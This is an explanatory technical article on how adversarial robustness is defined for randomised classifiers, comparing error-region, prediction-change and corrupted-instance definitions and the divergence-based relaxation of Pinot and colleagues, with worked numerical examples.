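# Defining adversarial robustness for randomised classifiers

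## Classifiers that answer at random

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as photographs into "cat", "dog" or "car". Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer, or at least the same answer, when someone alters an input slightly to cause an error. Most classifiers are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same input the same label. For these, we can define robustness simply by requiring that no small change to the input changes the label.

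Some classifiers, however, use random numbers when they choose a label, often as a defence against this kind of attack. Two runs on the same photograph may then return different labels even without an attacker, so the one-line definition has no fixed label to compare. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, observed that no existing definition of robustness covered such classifiers, and proposed one that compares the probabilities of the labels instead of the labels.

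### Inputs, labels and attacks

An input x is a list of numbers. For an image, the list has one number per pixel and colour channel. The ground truth c is the function that gives each input its correct label, c(x), out of K possible labels. A deterministic classifier h gives each input one fixed label, h(x), and it errs at x when h(x) differs from c(x).

An attacker adds a perturbation τ to the input x and submits x′ = x + τ. If x′ looks like x to a person but the classifier gets it wrong, x′ is an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace such examples to 2004 work on spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to generate them against neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's error. Vassilev and colleagues say that defence remains an unsolved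 problem and that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

"Looks like x to a person" is hard to put into a formula, so the literature instead limits the size of τ, as *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) explains. The attacker may use any τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ r, where r is the perturbation budget. The size ‖τ‖ is usually either the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) or the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single number). According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an ℓ₂ budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

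The budget r only approximates the changes an attacker might make. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which people evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking and blurring images, changes that a small norm does not describe well. All the definitions of robustness discussed here still take r as given.

### From one label to a distribution

A randomised classifier m gives each input x a probability distribution m(x) over the K labels. This distribution is a list of K non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The k-th number is the probability that a run of the classifier on x outputs label k.

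These are frequencies over repeated runs. Many deterministic networks also compute K scores that add up to 1 and look like m(x), but they report the label with the highest score. Such a network returns the same label every time it runs on x, so it is not a randomised classifier in this sense.

Suppose there are three labels and the first is correct. Let m(x) = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) at the original input x, and m(x′) = (0.62, 0.26, 0.12) at a perturbed input x′ within the budget. A system that picks one of 100 deterministic networks at random for each query could produce these probabilities. At x, 70 of the networks would answer with the first label, 20 with the second and 10 with the third. At x′, the counts would be 62, 26 and 12, so at least eight networks must have changed their answer between x and x′.

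One way to randomise a classifier is to pick among several models. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general form, in which the ensemble uses model d with probability α_d and the pick must be independent of the input. If the pick depended on the input, an attacker, who controls the input, could steer it towards a weak model.

*Faults That Fortify* (2026), a study of image networks on graphics chips run at reduced voltage, lists three other places where designers put randomness:

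- **The input.** The system adds random noise z to x and runs an ordinary classifier h on x + z. The probability of label k is then the probability that h(x + z) = k. Other systems resize or pad the image at random. Pinot and colleagues date the first explicit defence of this type to a 2017 competition, where one entry picked a geometric transformation of the image at random and classified the result.
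- **A hidden layer.** A network processes its input in a series of layers. The system runs the first i layers, adds noise to their output and passes the sum through the remaining layers.
- **The weights.** Bayesian methods end training with a probability distribution over the network's parameters, the posterior, instead of one best setting. Each run draws a fresh set of weights from it. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each run, has a similar effect.

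All of these fit one scheme, which *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) writes as h(x, R), where R is whatever is random, whether the noise, the index of the model or the weights. Fixing R gives a deterministic classifier, and m(x) is the distribution of h(x, R) as R varies. Because m(x) contains only the probabilities of the answers, two systems that work quite differently count as the same randomised classifier if their probabilities agree at every input.

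Deterministic classifiers are a special case. If h(x) is the second of three labels, the corresponding distribution is (0, 1, 0), which puts all its mass on one label and is called a Dirac measure. Any h can therefore be written as an m whose every m(x) is a Dirac measure, so the definition covers classifiers with and without randomness, as Pinot and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper. Any definition of robustness for m ought to agree with the existing definition for h when every m(x) is a Dirac measure.

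### Two ways to report a label

A user normally wants one label and not a list of probabilities, so a prediction rule has to turn m(x) into an answer.

The sampling rule draws the label at random from m(x), which in practice means running the classifier once and reporting its output. In the example, the rule is correct with probability 0.70 at x and 0.62 at x′.

The mode rule outputs the most probable label under m(x), which makes the classifier deterministic. In the example, it outputs the first label at both x and x′.

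Both papers by Pinot and colleagues include the sampling rule in their definition of a randomised classifier, so one gets an answer for x by sampling from m(x). Randomised smoothing is based on the mode rule. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the input and return the class that the underlying classifier is most likely to give, leaving the answer undefined when two classes tie. In 2019, Pinot and colleagues distinguished the noisy network, which they studied, from the new classifier that randomised smoothing builds from it.

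The mode rule uses the probabilities in m(x), which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate them from many noisy runs, with a chance of error that they can make as small as they like. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) states the rule in the same form and uses the same kind of estimate. A vote over a finite number of fresh runs is still random. With three runs at x in the example, the first label comes up at least twice with probability 0.784, which is better than a single draw but far from certain.

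*Distributional Adversarial Loss* describes a way to remove the remaining randomness by drawing the values R₁, …, R_t once, in advance, and taking the majority vote over those values for every input. The motive is that in critical decisions the same input should always get the same label. The resulting classifier is deterministic, though it may differ from the exact mode rule where the vote is close.

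### Error, risk and adversarial risk

For a deterministic classifier the 0/1 loss is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. For a randomised classifier Pinot and colleagues use the average of that loss over the random draw. This is simply the probability of error:

L(m(x), y) = P[ŷ ≠ y], where ŷ is a label drawn from m(x) and y is the correct label.

In the example, the loss is 0.30 at x and 0.38 at x′. For a distribution with only one label, the formula again gives 0 or 1. This loss assumes the sampling rule. Under the mode rule, the loss is 0 at both inputs, so a reported error for a randomised classifier means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

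The risk is the average loss over inputs x that arrive in the ordinary way, without an attacker:

R(m) = E[ L(m(x), c(x)) ].

Pinot and colleagues write this slightly more generally. They draw the input and label together, so the same image could have different labels on different draws. With a ground truth c, each input has exactly one correct label, so the two versions are equivalent.

The adversarial risk lets the attacker move each input, within the budget, to where the classifier errs most:

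R_adv(m; r) = E[ sup L(m(x + τ), c(x)) ], with the supremum over all τ such that ‖τ‖ ≤ r.

The supremum is the largest value of the loss that perturbations within the budget can reach or approach. Since τ = 0 is always allowed, the adversarial risk is never lower than the risk. The formula compares the answer at x + τ with c(x), the correct label of the original input. In the example, if x′ is the worst point within the budget, x contributes 0.30 to the risk and 0.38 to the adversarial risk.

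The attacker chooses τ before the classifier makes its random draw, so the attacker can only maximise the average error over draws. An attacker who knew beforehand which of the 100 networks would answer could tailor a perturbation to that network and would do at least as well, usually better. Actual attacks on randomised classifiers also target the average error. Expectation Over Transformation, which Pinot and colleagues used in 2019 to test their own networks, averages over the network's randomness when it crafts the perturbation.

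The ordinary risk is easier to measure than m(x). In their 2021 experiments, Pinot and colleagues ran the noisy network once per image and found that accuracy over the whole test set was stable. This is because, with independent noise on 10,000 images, the random draws give the measured accuracy a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. But a single run on a single image gives almost no information about the probabilities at that image.

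### Why equality fails as a test

Loss and risk extend easily from h to m because we can average them. The robustness condition h(x) = h(x′) is harder to average because it is an equation between two labels.

Two labels drawn independently at the same input x can differ, so a mismatch between a label drawn at x and one drawn at x′ does not by itself show that the change in input had an effect. If the three labels have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at x, two draws there match with probability 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.54 and differ with probability 0.46.

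The same calculation works for two different inputs. If p and q are the distributions at x and x′, independent draws disagree with probability 1 − Σ pₖqₖ, an expression that Pinot and colleagues use in one of their 2021 proofs. In the example this probability is 0.502, so the perturbation adds about four percentage points to the 46% disagreement rate without it.

In an extreme case, a classifier ignores its input and picks one of three labels with equal probability. Two runs on the same input then give different labels two-thirds of the time. This classifier is useless, but no attacker can make it worse. A test that rates it as fragile is measuring the spread of m(x) rather than the effect of the attack.

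The other candidate requires the distributions themselves to be equal, m(x) = m(x′). For one-label distributions this reduces to h(x) = h(x′), so it passes the check on the deterministic case. It is far too strict for most other classifiers. Suppose there are two labels, a flat boundary between them and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the input. If x lies at distance d on the correct side, the probability of the correct label is Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Any step towards the boundary, however short, lowers that probability and so breaks the equality. With the 100 networks, equality fails as soon as one of them changes its label.

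These changes are often harmless. Under Gaussian noise of this kind, the probabilities move gradually. A result that Cohen and colleagues report implies that lowering a label's probability from 0.70 to 0.62 takes a perturbation of ℓ₂ size at least 0.22σ. Requiring the distributions to be equal ignores the size of the change, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.699 counts the same as a fall from 0.70 to 0.05.

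An outside observer could not verify it either. Pinot and colleagues noted in 2019 that one may have access only to the output labels, not to the distribution behind them. After 1,000 runs at x, the estimate of 0.70 still has a standard error of about 0.014, which is too large to distinguish 0.70 from 0.699.

A workable definition therefore needs a measure of how far m(x′) is from m(x) and a limit on that distance. Pinot and colleagues use a divergence, a number for how far apart two distributions are, and call the limit ε. Their two main choices of divergence are total variation distance and Rényi divergence.

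## Three definitions of robustness for deterministic classifiers

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack on a classifier, even one that always gives the same answer to the same input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted existing definitions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* by what each compares with h(x′), the label the classifier gives the perturbed input.

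| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |

Under the error-region definition, the attacker tries to move x into the error region, the set of inputs on which the classifier h and the ground truth c differ. The prediction-change definition compares h's prediction on the perturbed input with its prediction on x, regardless of the ground truth. Under the corrupted-instance definition, h has to predict the correct label of x from a corrupted copy.

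Suppose x is a handwritten 3 that the classifier labels correctly, and the budget is large enough to change x into an image x′ that is a genuine 8. If the classifier labels x′ as 8, it is correct, so the attack fails under the error-region definition. The attack succeeds under the other two because the label is no longer 3. If the classifier still labels x′ as 3, the attack succeeds under the error-region definition and fails under the other two.

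Each definition gives a risk, which is the probability that a randomly drawn input x has a successful perturbation within the budget r:

Risk_ER(r) = P[ h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ within distance r of x ]

Risk_PC(r) = P[ h(x′) ≠ h(x) for some x′ within distance r of x ]

Risk_CI(r) = P[ h(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′ within distance r of x ]

When r = 0, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks both equal the ordinary risk, and the prediction-change risk is zero. For a deterministic classifier, the adversarial risk R_adv defined earlier is the corrupted-instance risk. The prediction-change definition is the requirement that no small change to the input changes the label. The divergence-based definition extends this to randomised classifiers by comparing m(x′) with m(x).

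Diochnos and colleagues also define a robustness that needs no budget. For the error region it is

Rob_ER = E[ inf{ r : h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ within distance r of x } ],

the expected distance from a random input to the error region. An input already in the region contributes 0. If the region is empty, no distance is enough and the robustness is infinite. Replacing the condition inside the braces gives the prediction-change and corrupted-instance versions.

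### When the definitions agree

The error-region and prediction-change definitions coincide under two assumptions. Initial correctness means that the classifier is right at the original input, so h(x) = c(x). Truth proximity, as Diochnos and colleagues call it, means that the true label does not change within the budget, so c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ within distance r of x. Together, these assumptions make h(x), c(x) and c(x′) the same label, so comparing h(x′) with any of them gives the same result.

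Truth proximity alone makes the corrupted-instance definition agree with the error-region definition, and initial correctness alone makes it agree with prediction change. If initial correctness fails on some inputs, the corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks can differ only through those misclassified inputs, so they differ by at most the ordinary risk. If truth proximity fails on some inputs, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks differ by at most the probability that a random input lies within r of a point with a different correct label.

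Truth proximity is plausible for photographs and small perturbation budgets, since x′ looks like x to a person. Initial correctness fails wherever the classifier misclassifies the unperturbed input x. With a 5% error rate, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks differ by at most five percentage points.

Mistakes also matter when the perturbation is fixed in advance, like sensor noise, rather than worst-case. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives a formula for the corrupted-instance accuracy of unbiased classifiers, which output every label equally often. If A is the ordinary accuracy and S is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same after the perturbation, the corrupted-instance accuracy is AS + (1 − A)(1 − S). With A = 0.9 and S = 0.8 this gives 0.74, of which 0.02 comes from inputs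 where the perturbation corrects a mistake. The formula is exact for two labels if being right at x and keeping the same label are independent events. Liu points out that when A is below one half, making the classifier more stable lowers its accuracy on perturbed inputs.

### A worked example on random bits

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. An input is a string of n bits, all strings are equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits where they differ. The ground truth is a monotone conjunction, which outputs 1 when every bit on a certain list is 1 and 0 otherwise. The classifier is also a monotone conjunction, but its list may be wrong.

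Suppose the true label is x₁ AND x₂, but the classifier outputs 1 only when those two bits and eight irrelevant bits are all 1. It is wrong when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and at least one irrelevant bit is 0, which happens with probability 1/4 × 255/256, or about 24.9%.

To change the classifier's prediction from 0 to 1, an attacker must set all ten of its bits to 1. On average, five of them are 0. If all ten are already 1, flipping any one of them changes the prediction. Diochnos and colleagues give the formula |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) for a classifier with |h| variables, which for ten variables is 5 + 1/1024, or about 5.00 bits.

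Reaching the error region is much easier. The attacker has to set x₁ and x₂ to 1, which takes one flip on average, and needs at least one of the eight needless bits to be 0. The second condition already holds unless all eight are 1, which has probability 1/256 and requires one more flip. The error-region robustness is therefore 1 + 1/256, or about 1.004 bits.

Under the corrupted-instance definition, direct counting gives an average of 4 + 1/1024 bits. This is lower than under prediction change because inputs the classifier already gets wrong count as distance 0.

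Now let the truth require all ten bits as well, so that h = c. The error region is then empty, so the error-region robustness is infinite. The prediction-change robustness stays at 5.001 because it depends only on the classifier, which has not changed.

| | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight needless variables: average bits to succeed | 1.004 | 4.001 | 5.001 |
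| Eight needless variables: risk with a one-bit budget | 74.8% | 25.2% | 1.1% |
| h = c, ten variables: average bits to succeed | infinite | 5.001 | 5.001 |
| h = c, ten variables: risk with a one-bit budget | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With eight unnecessary variables, an attacker who can flip one bit can make the classifier wrong about the perturbed input 75% of the time, but can change its prediction only about 1% of the time. Most of the attacks that cause errors change the true label from 0 to 1 while the classifier still predicts 0.

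The same pattern holds for conjunctions of any size. Diochnos and colleagues prove that whenever h ≠ c, error-region robustness grows in proportion to the length of the shorter list, while the other two kinds grow with the length of the classifier's list, also in proportion. The difference was large in their experiments with FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm. FIND-S starts from the conjunction of all the variables (100 in these experiments) and drops those that are 0 in any example with label 1. When the truth had 20 or more variables, inputs with label 1 were so rare that the 7,232 training examples almost never included one, and the algorithm kept all 100 variables. The resulting classifier's ordinary error was below one in ten thousand. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were both about 50 bits, but its error-region robustness was about half the number of variables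 in the truth, or roughly 10 bits for a truth with 20.

The gap depends on the algorithm. The team also tested a local-search method that adds, removes and swaps variables, and it produced conjunctions no longer than the true one. The three measures were much closer together for these conjunctions, except where the method found the true conjunction exactly and the error-region robustness was infinite.

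### What a learner can achieve under each definition

The choice of definition also affects whether a learning algorithm can succeed. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues studied this for inputs made of bits in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). They call the error-region risk "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the budget.

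The corrupted-instance definition can make a problem impossible to solve robustly, even for a learner that knows the ground truth. One example is a parity function, which outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer, so the ground truth itself has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 if the adversary can flip one bit. Yet parities are easy to learn from ordinary examples. Under the error-region definition, the ground truth always has risk 0.

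Error-region robustness is still hard to learn. Gourdeau and colleagues show that, even when the attacker can flip only one bit, no learner can achieve it efficiently for every input distribution unless the set of possible true functions is trivial (at most two functions, which disagree on every input). "Efficiently" here means from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the input length and the required precision.

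For example, suppose the true rule is either "output x₁" or "output x₂", and x₁ = x₂ in every input that the distribution produces. The learner cannot tell from examples which rule is true, and without an attacker this makes no difference. An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree, so any classifier must be wrong on it under one of them. For at least one of the two rules, the learner's error-region risk is at least 1/2 on average.

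The difficulty persists under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that learners can efficiently and robustly learn monotone conjunctions if the attacker's budget grows no faster than the logarithm of n, but not if it grows faster. Suppose the correct conjunction is one of two, each of which requires 20 bits to be 1, with no bit in common. A random input satisfies either one with a probability of about one in a million, so 10,000 training examples will very probably all have the label 0, and the learner cannot tell from them which conjunction is correct. Yet an attacker with a budget of 10 bits can change more than half of all inputs so that their correct label becomes 1.

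A classifier that always answers 0 in this setting does very well under two of the definitions, with a prediction-change risk of zero and a corrupted-instance risk of about one in a million. But its error-region risk is 59%, which is the probability that at least 10 of the 20 relevant bits are already 1.

The error-region definition tests the classifier on inputs that the distribution may never produce, and random examples give little information about those inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues note that this difficulty disappears for monotone conjunctions if the learner can ask for the correct label of any input it chooses. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the labels of the original inputs, so more positive results are possible. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) uses a loss that compares the answer at the perturbed input with the original label,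 and its title states a positive result for a broad family of learning problems.

One of Gourdeau and colleagues' hardness results holds under both definitions. They take a problem that is computationally hard to learn, repeat every input bit many times, and append the correct label as a final bit. Without an attacker, a learner can read the label from the last bit. An attacker can flip that bit, which leaves the learner with the original hard problem, but the repetition prevents the attacker from changing the input's true label. Truth proximity therefore holds, and the error-region and corrupted-instance risks coincide.

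### Which definition to use

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because a successful attack then always produces a wrong answer and a perfect classifier has zero risk. Under either of the other definitions, a perfect classifier can have a large risk, as the parity function does. They accept that the alternatives may serve as approximations when c(x′) is unavailable, but they want to define robustness separately from how it is estimated. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer the error-region definition, because they think the attacker's power should come from making the classifier and the truth disagree. However, they have doubts after their negative results, and suggest that requiring correctness throughout a ball may be too much.

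In practice, though, c(x′) is usually unknown, because a test set labels only its own images and not every variant an attacker could make from them. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, therefore call the error-region definition "typically not measurable" and use the corrupted-instance definition. They object to prediction change as a measure of overall performance because a network that always gives the same wrong answer satisfies it. Liu (2026) also prefers the corrupted-instance definition because the true class is seldom accessible, and warns that confusing the definitions has led to claims that only seem to contradict each other. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), researchers have studied the error-region definition much less than the corrupted-instance one.

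Missing labels are a good reason to estimate the corrupted-instance risk, but that risk still does not measure correctness. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a rose hip, altered in several ways that all have the same, very large ℓ∞ size. Noise, blur and a change of saturation leave a recognisable rose hip, while another change turns the picture into one of a different class. A classifier that labels the original photograph correctly and keeps that label under every change of this size must mislabel the last picture. Reducing the allowed size excludes that picture, but also the harmless changes.

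Their remedy is to keep comparing h(x′) with c(x) but measure perturbations differently. A change counts as large if it points towards training examples of other classes, so a given budget allows heavy blur but excludes a much smaller change that alters the class. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead lets the budget vary between inputs. The classifier must keep its label constant around x only as far as the Bayes predictor (the classifier with the lowest achievable error) does. The paper notes that this loss cannot be straightforwardly estimated from data, because the Bayes predictor is unknown. For graph data, *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) adds a penalty for "over-robust" classifiers, which keep their label where a reference classifier changes its own. If the reference is Bayes optimal and the learner can represent a Bayes-optimal classifier,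 minimising the combined loss yields one, which removes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

All of these proposals need some information about where the true label changes. The lack of this information was an objection to the error-region definition, but these proposals may need only a rough estimate.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, calculate how much the distinction matters in a case where the truth is known. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's label but leaves unchanged the true score that determines the correct label. In their simplest model, the true boundary and the classifier's boundary are both flat, so a consistent attack must move parallel to the true boundary. For Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and an ℓ₂ budget r, the risk from consistent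 attacks equals the ordinary corrupted-instance risk at the smaller budget r sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two boundaries.

At 30 degrees, an attacker who must keep the true score fixed does the same damage as an unrestricted attacker with half the budget. At zero degrees, the classifier is perfect and no consistent attack exists, but the corrupted-instance risk still counts every input within r of the boundary as a failure. Consistency fixes the whole score, not just the label, so the consistent risk is a lower bound on the damage from attacks that preserve the correct label. The corrupted-instance risk is an upper bound on that damage.

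## From equal outputs to a bound on their divergence

Pinot and colleagues defined robustness for randomised classifiers by relaxing the prediction-change definition, not the error-region definition that Diochnos and colleagues recommend. The 2019 paper by Pinot and colleagues describes an attacker who wants the label at x′ to differ from the correct label. In practice, the attacker has no access to the ground truth, so they use prediction change instead. The resulting definition compares the classifier's outputs with each other and does not use the ground truth c.

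### From a yes-or-no distance to a tolerance

The prediction-change risk of a deterministic classifier h is the probability that h(x′) ≠ h(x) for some x′ within distance r of x. It can be extended to randomised classifiers by comparing distributions instead of labels. The trivial distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise. If m(x) is the distribution that puts all its mass on h(x), then h(x′) ≠ h(x) exactly when the trivial distance between m(x′) and m(x) is 1. Replacing the label comparison with this distance leaves the risk of h unchanged and gives a formula that applies to any randomised classifier. For most randomised classifiers, however, requiring the two distributions to be identical is too strict.

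Next, replace the trivial distance with a divergence D. This step alone relaxes nothing. Total variation distance and Rényi divergence are 0 for identical distributions and positive for all others, so the condition D(m(x′), m(x)) > 0 is still a test of equality. The relaxation comes from raising the threshold from 0 to a tolerance ε:

Risk_PC(r, ε) = P[ D(m(x′), m(x)) > ε for some x′ within distance r of x ].

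In the example with m(x) = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and m(x′) = (0.62, 0.26, 0.12), the total variation distance is 0.08, which equals the drop in the first label's probability. The change is acceptable at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.05.

Suppose we draw a label at x and a label at x′ together, so that they agree as often as possible while each keeps its own probabilities. The total variation distance is the probability that they differ. In the system of 100 networks, we would use the same network for both draws, and at least eight networks must answer differently at x and x′. Pinot and colleagues use this interpretation to present total variation distance as a relaxation of the trivial distance.

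Under this definition, a classifier that ignores its input and guesses is also robust for any budget, even with ε = 0, because D is always 0.

### Two versions of the definition

In the 2019 version, m is robust with parameters r, ε and γ if Risk_PC(r, ε) ≤ γ. A share γ of inputs may therefore violate the bound. In their 2021 preprint, Pinot and colleagues drop γ and apply the bound everywhere:

D(m(x), m(x′)) ≤ ε for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r.

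The 2022 journal version keeps this definition. In it, Pinot and colleagues list four ways they extended the 2019 paper, and removing γ is not one of them. They may have seen this as a small change, since their 2019 theorem on injected noise already gave a bound at every input.

A one-dimensional example shows what the parameters do. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes from A to B at 0.5. The example uses r = 0.02, ε = 0.1 and total variation distance as D. The table compares four classifiers. Each "ramp" is a classifier whose probability of answering B rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the stated interval.

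| Classifier | Largest change within r | Inputs that violate ε = 0.1 | Bound holds everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold at 0.5 | 1 | 4% | no |
| Steep ramp, 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.2 | 12% | no |
| Gentle ramp, 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 | none | yes |
| Coin flip at every input | 0 | none | yes |

A larger r makes the definition stricter, while a larger ε or γ makes it looser. The steep ramp would satisfy the bound everywhere if ε rose to 0.2 or r fell to 0.01. The sharp threshold would still fail at any ε below 1, but with r = 0.01 only 2% of inputs would violate the bound.

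The share γ reflects how many inputs violate the bound but not the size of the violations, which can produce odd rankings. At γ = 0.05, the sharp threshold is robust and the steep ramp is not, although an attacker can completely reverse the threshold's answer but can shift the ramp's probabilities by only 0.2.

The 2019 version with γ = 0 is also weaker than the everywhere version, because it ignores inputs that the distribution never produces. Suppose the distribution produces no inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. The sharp threshold then satisfies the 2019 version with γ = 0, since no input that occurs lies within 0.02 of 0.5, but it still fails the everywhere version at 0.5. For images, the everywhere version covers random static as well as photographs.

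A smaller difference arises when D is not symmetric, as with most Rényi divergences. The 2019 formula puts the perturbed input first, and swapping the two arguments could change the result. The order does not matter in the everywhere version, because it includes every pair of inputs in both orders.

Deterministic definitions can also allow a share of failures. *Concave Certificates* (2026) restates one that allows at most a share δ of the data points to have a perturbation within the budget that makes the predicted label wrong. δ plays the same role as γ, but this is a corrupted-instance definition because it compares the prediction with the true label.

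Measuring γ is difficult because it requires a search around every input. For a deterministic classifier, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound based on pairs of independent random inputs. If two inputs are within the budget of each other and their labels differ, both are vulnerable, so the share of vulnerable inputs is at least the probability of drawing such a pair. The same argument works for the relaxed definition, with "D exceeds ε" in place of "the labels differ". The bound can be very loose. For the sharp threshold it is 0.04%, when the true share is 4%. For photographs and a small budget it is close to zero, because two unrelated photographs are almost never that close to each other.

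Another relaxation still requires equal labels, but only for most perturbed inputs. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses it where people add noise to their own data before sending it to a classifier. The label at the noisy input must match the label at the original with probability at least 1 − τ. This condition suits random noise but doesn't rule out an attack. A random point within 0.02 of x = 0.49 lies past the sharp threshold only a quarter of the time, so x passes with τ = 0.25, even though an attacker can choose such a point.

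### What the definition requires of deterministic classifiers

For a deterministic classifier, m(x) and m(x′) each put all their mass on one label. Their total variation distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. A bound of ε on this distance therefore requires the labels to match if ε is below 1, and always holds if ε = 1. Rényi divergence is infinite between distributions that put all their mass on different labels, so any finite bound on it also requires the labels to match.

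The 2019 version thus reduces to the ordinary prediction-change definition, with a certain share of failures allowed. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) note this agreement in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, using the trivial distance for D.

The everywhere version is much stricter for deterministic classifiers, because only a classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies it. Any two inputs can be joined by a straight line, with points placed along it so that neighbours are at most r apart. Neighbouring points must have the same label, so the two inputs must too. The same conclusion holds in any connected input space. It also holds when pixels are rounded to whole brightness levels, if the budget allows a change of one level in one pixel, because a series of such changes can turn any image into any other.

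In 2021, Pinot and colleagues started from a different deterministic test, which requires h(x) = h(x′) only when x comes from the data distribution and h labels x correctly. A useful classifier can pass this test if inputs of different classes are far enough apart.

They leave out the correctness condition for randomised classifiers because, if m(x) gives the correct label a high probability and m(x′) is close to m(x), then m(x′) does too. This reason covers only inputs on which the classifier already does well. The bound also applies to inputs on which it does badly, where it limits how much a perturbation can improve the answer. For example, if the correct label has probability 0.1 at x and the total variation tolerance is 0.1, the label has probability at most 0.2 anywhere within the perturbation budget.

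### The transition zone

Randomised classifiers can satisfy the everywhere version without being constant because their probabilities can change a little at a time. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the change over several steps is at most the sum of the changes in each step. If n steps of length at most r lead from x to z, then

D(m(x), m(z)) ≤ nε.

Suppose a classifier with two labels outputs label A with probability 0.95 at x and 0.05 at z. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is 0.9. With ε = 0.1, a path from x to z needs at least nine steps of length at most r, so the two inputs must be more than 8r apart. The classifier is less sure of its answer in the transition zone between them than at either end.

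| Tolerance ε | Fewest steps of length r to move 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 |

The size of the input space limits how small ε can be. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1, two images are at most √3072, or about 55.4, apart in the ℓ₂ norm. With r = 0.5, at most 111 steps connect any two images, so a classifier that moves 0.9 of its probability between some two images needs an ε of at least 0.0081. The classes in a real data set are closer together than opposite corners of the space, so the smallest useful ε is larger.

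Random noise can create such a zone in a classifier with a sharp boundary. In the one-dimensional example, adding a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to the input before applying the threshold at 0.5 produces the gentle ramp from 0.4 to 0.6. Each run still has a sharp threshold, but its position varies, and the attacker has to choose the perturbation before knowing where the threshold will be.

Gaussian noise needs a wider zone than an even slope does for the same tolerance, because the probabilities change fastest at the boundary and more slowly further away. With a flat boundary and just enough noise to meet ε = 0.1, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 over a distance of about 13r, compared with 9r for an even slope.

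An ensemble spreads its thresholds in the same way. Suppose the system picks one of 100 deterministic classifiers at random. Each has its own threshold on the line and answers A to the left of it. A tolerance of 0.1 then means no two inputs within r of each other may have more than ten thresholds between them. Each classifier can still change its answer after a tiny perturbation.

Pinot and colleagues call their definition a local Lipschitz condition, but it is weaker than an ordinary Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in proportion to the distance, for instance D(m(x), m(x′)) ≤ (ε/r)‖x − x′‖. Their definition allows a change of up to ε even over a very short distance. For example, the probabilities jump by 0.01 when an input crosses one of the 100 thresholds.

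The transition zone limits how much an attack can change the probability of each answer. At x = 0.49, an attacker who moves the input to 0.51 always changes the sharp threshold's answer. With the gentle ramp, the same move raises the probability of answering B from 0.45 to 0.55. The limit holds at every input and requires no knowledge of the data distribution.

The drawback of the gentle ramp is more error when there is no attack. Under the sampling rule, it gets 5% of all inputs wrong in this example, while the sharp threshold makes no errors. If an attacker can move each input by 0.02, and we judge the answers by the correct labels of the original inputs, the error rises to 7.2% for the ramp and 4% for the threshold. The attack adds less error to the ramp, but the threshold is still more accurate. How much error the zone adds depends on how many inputs fall inside it.

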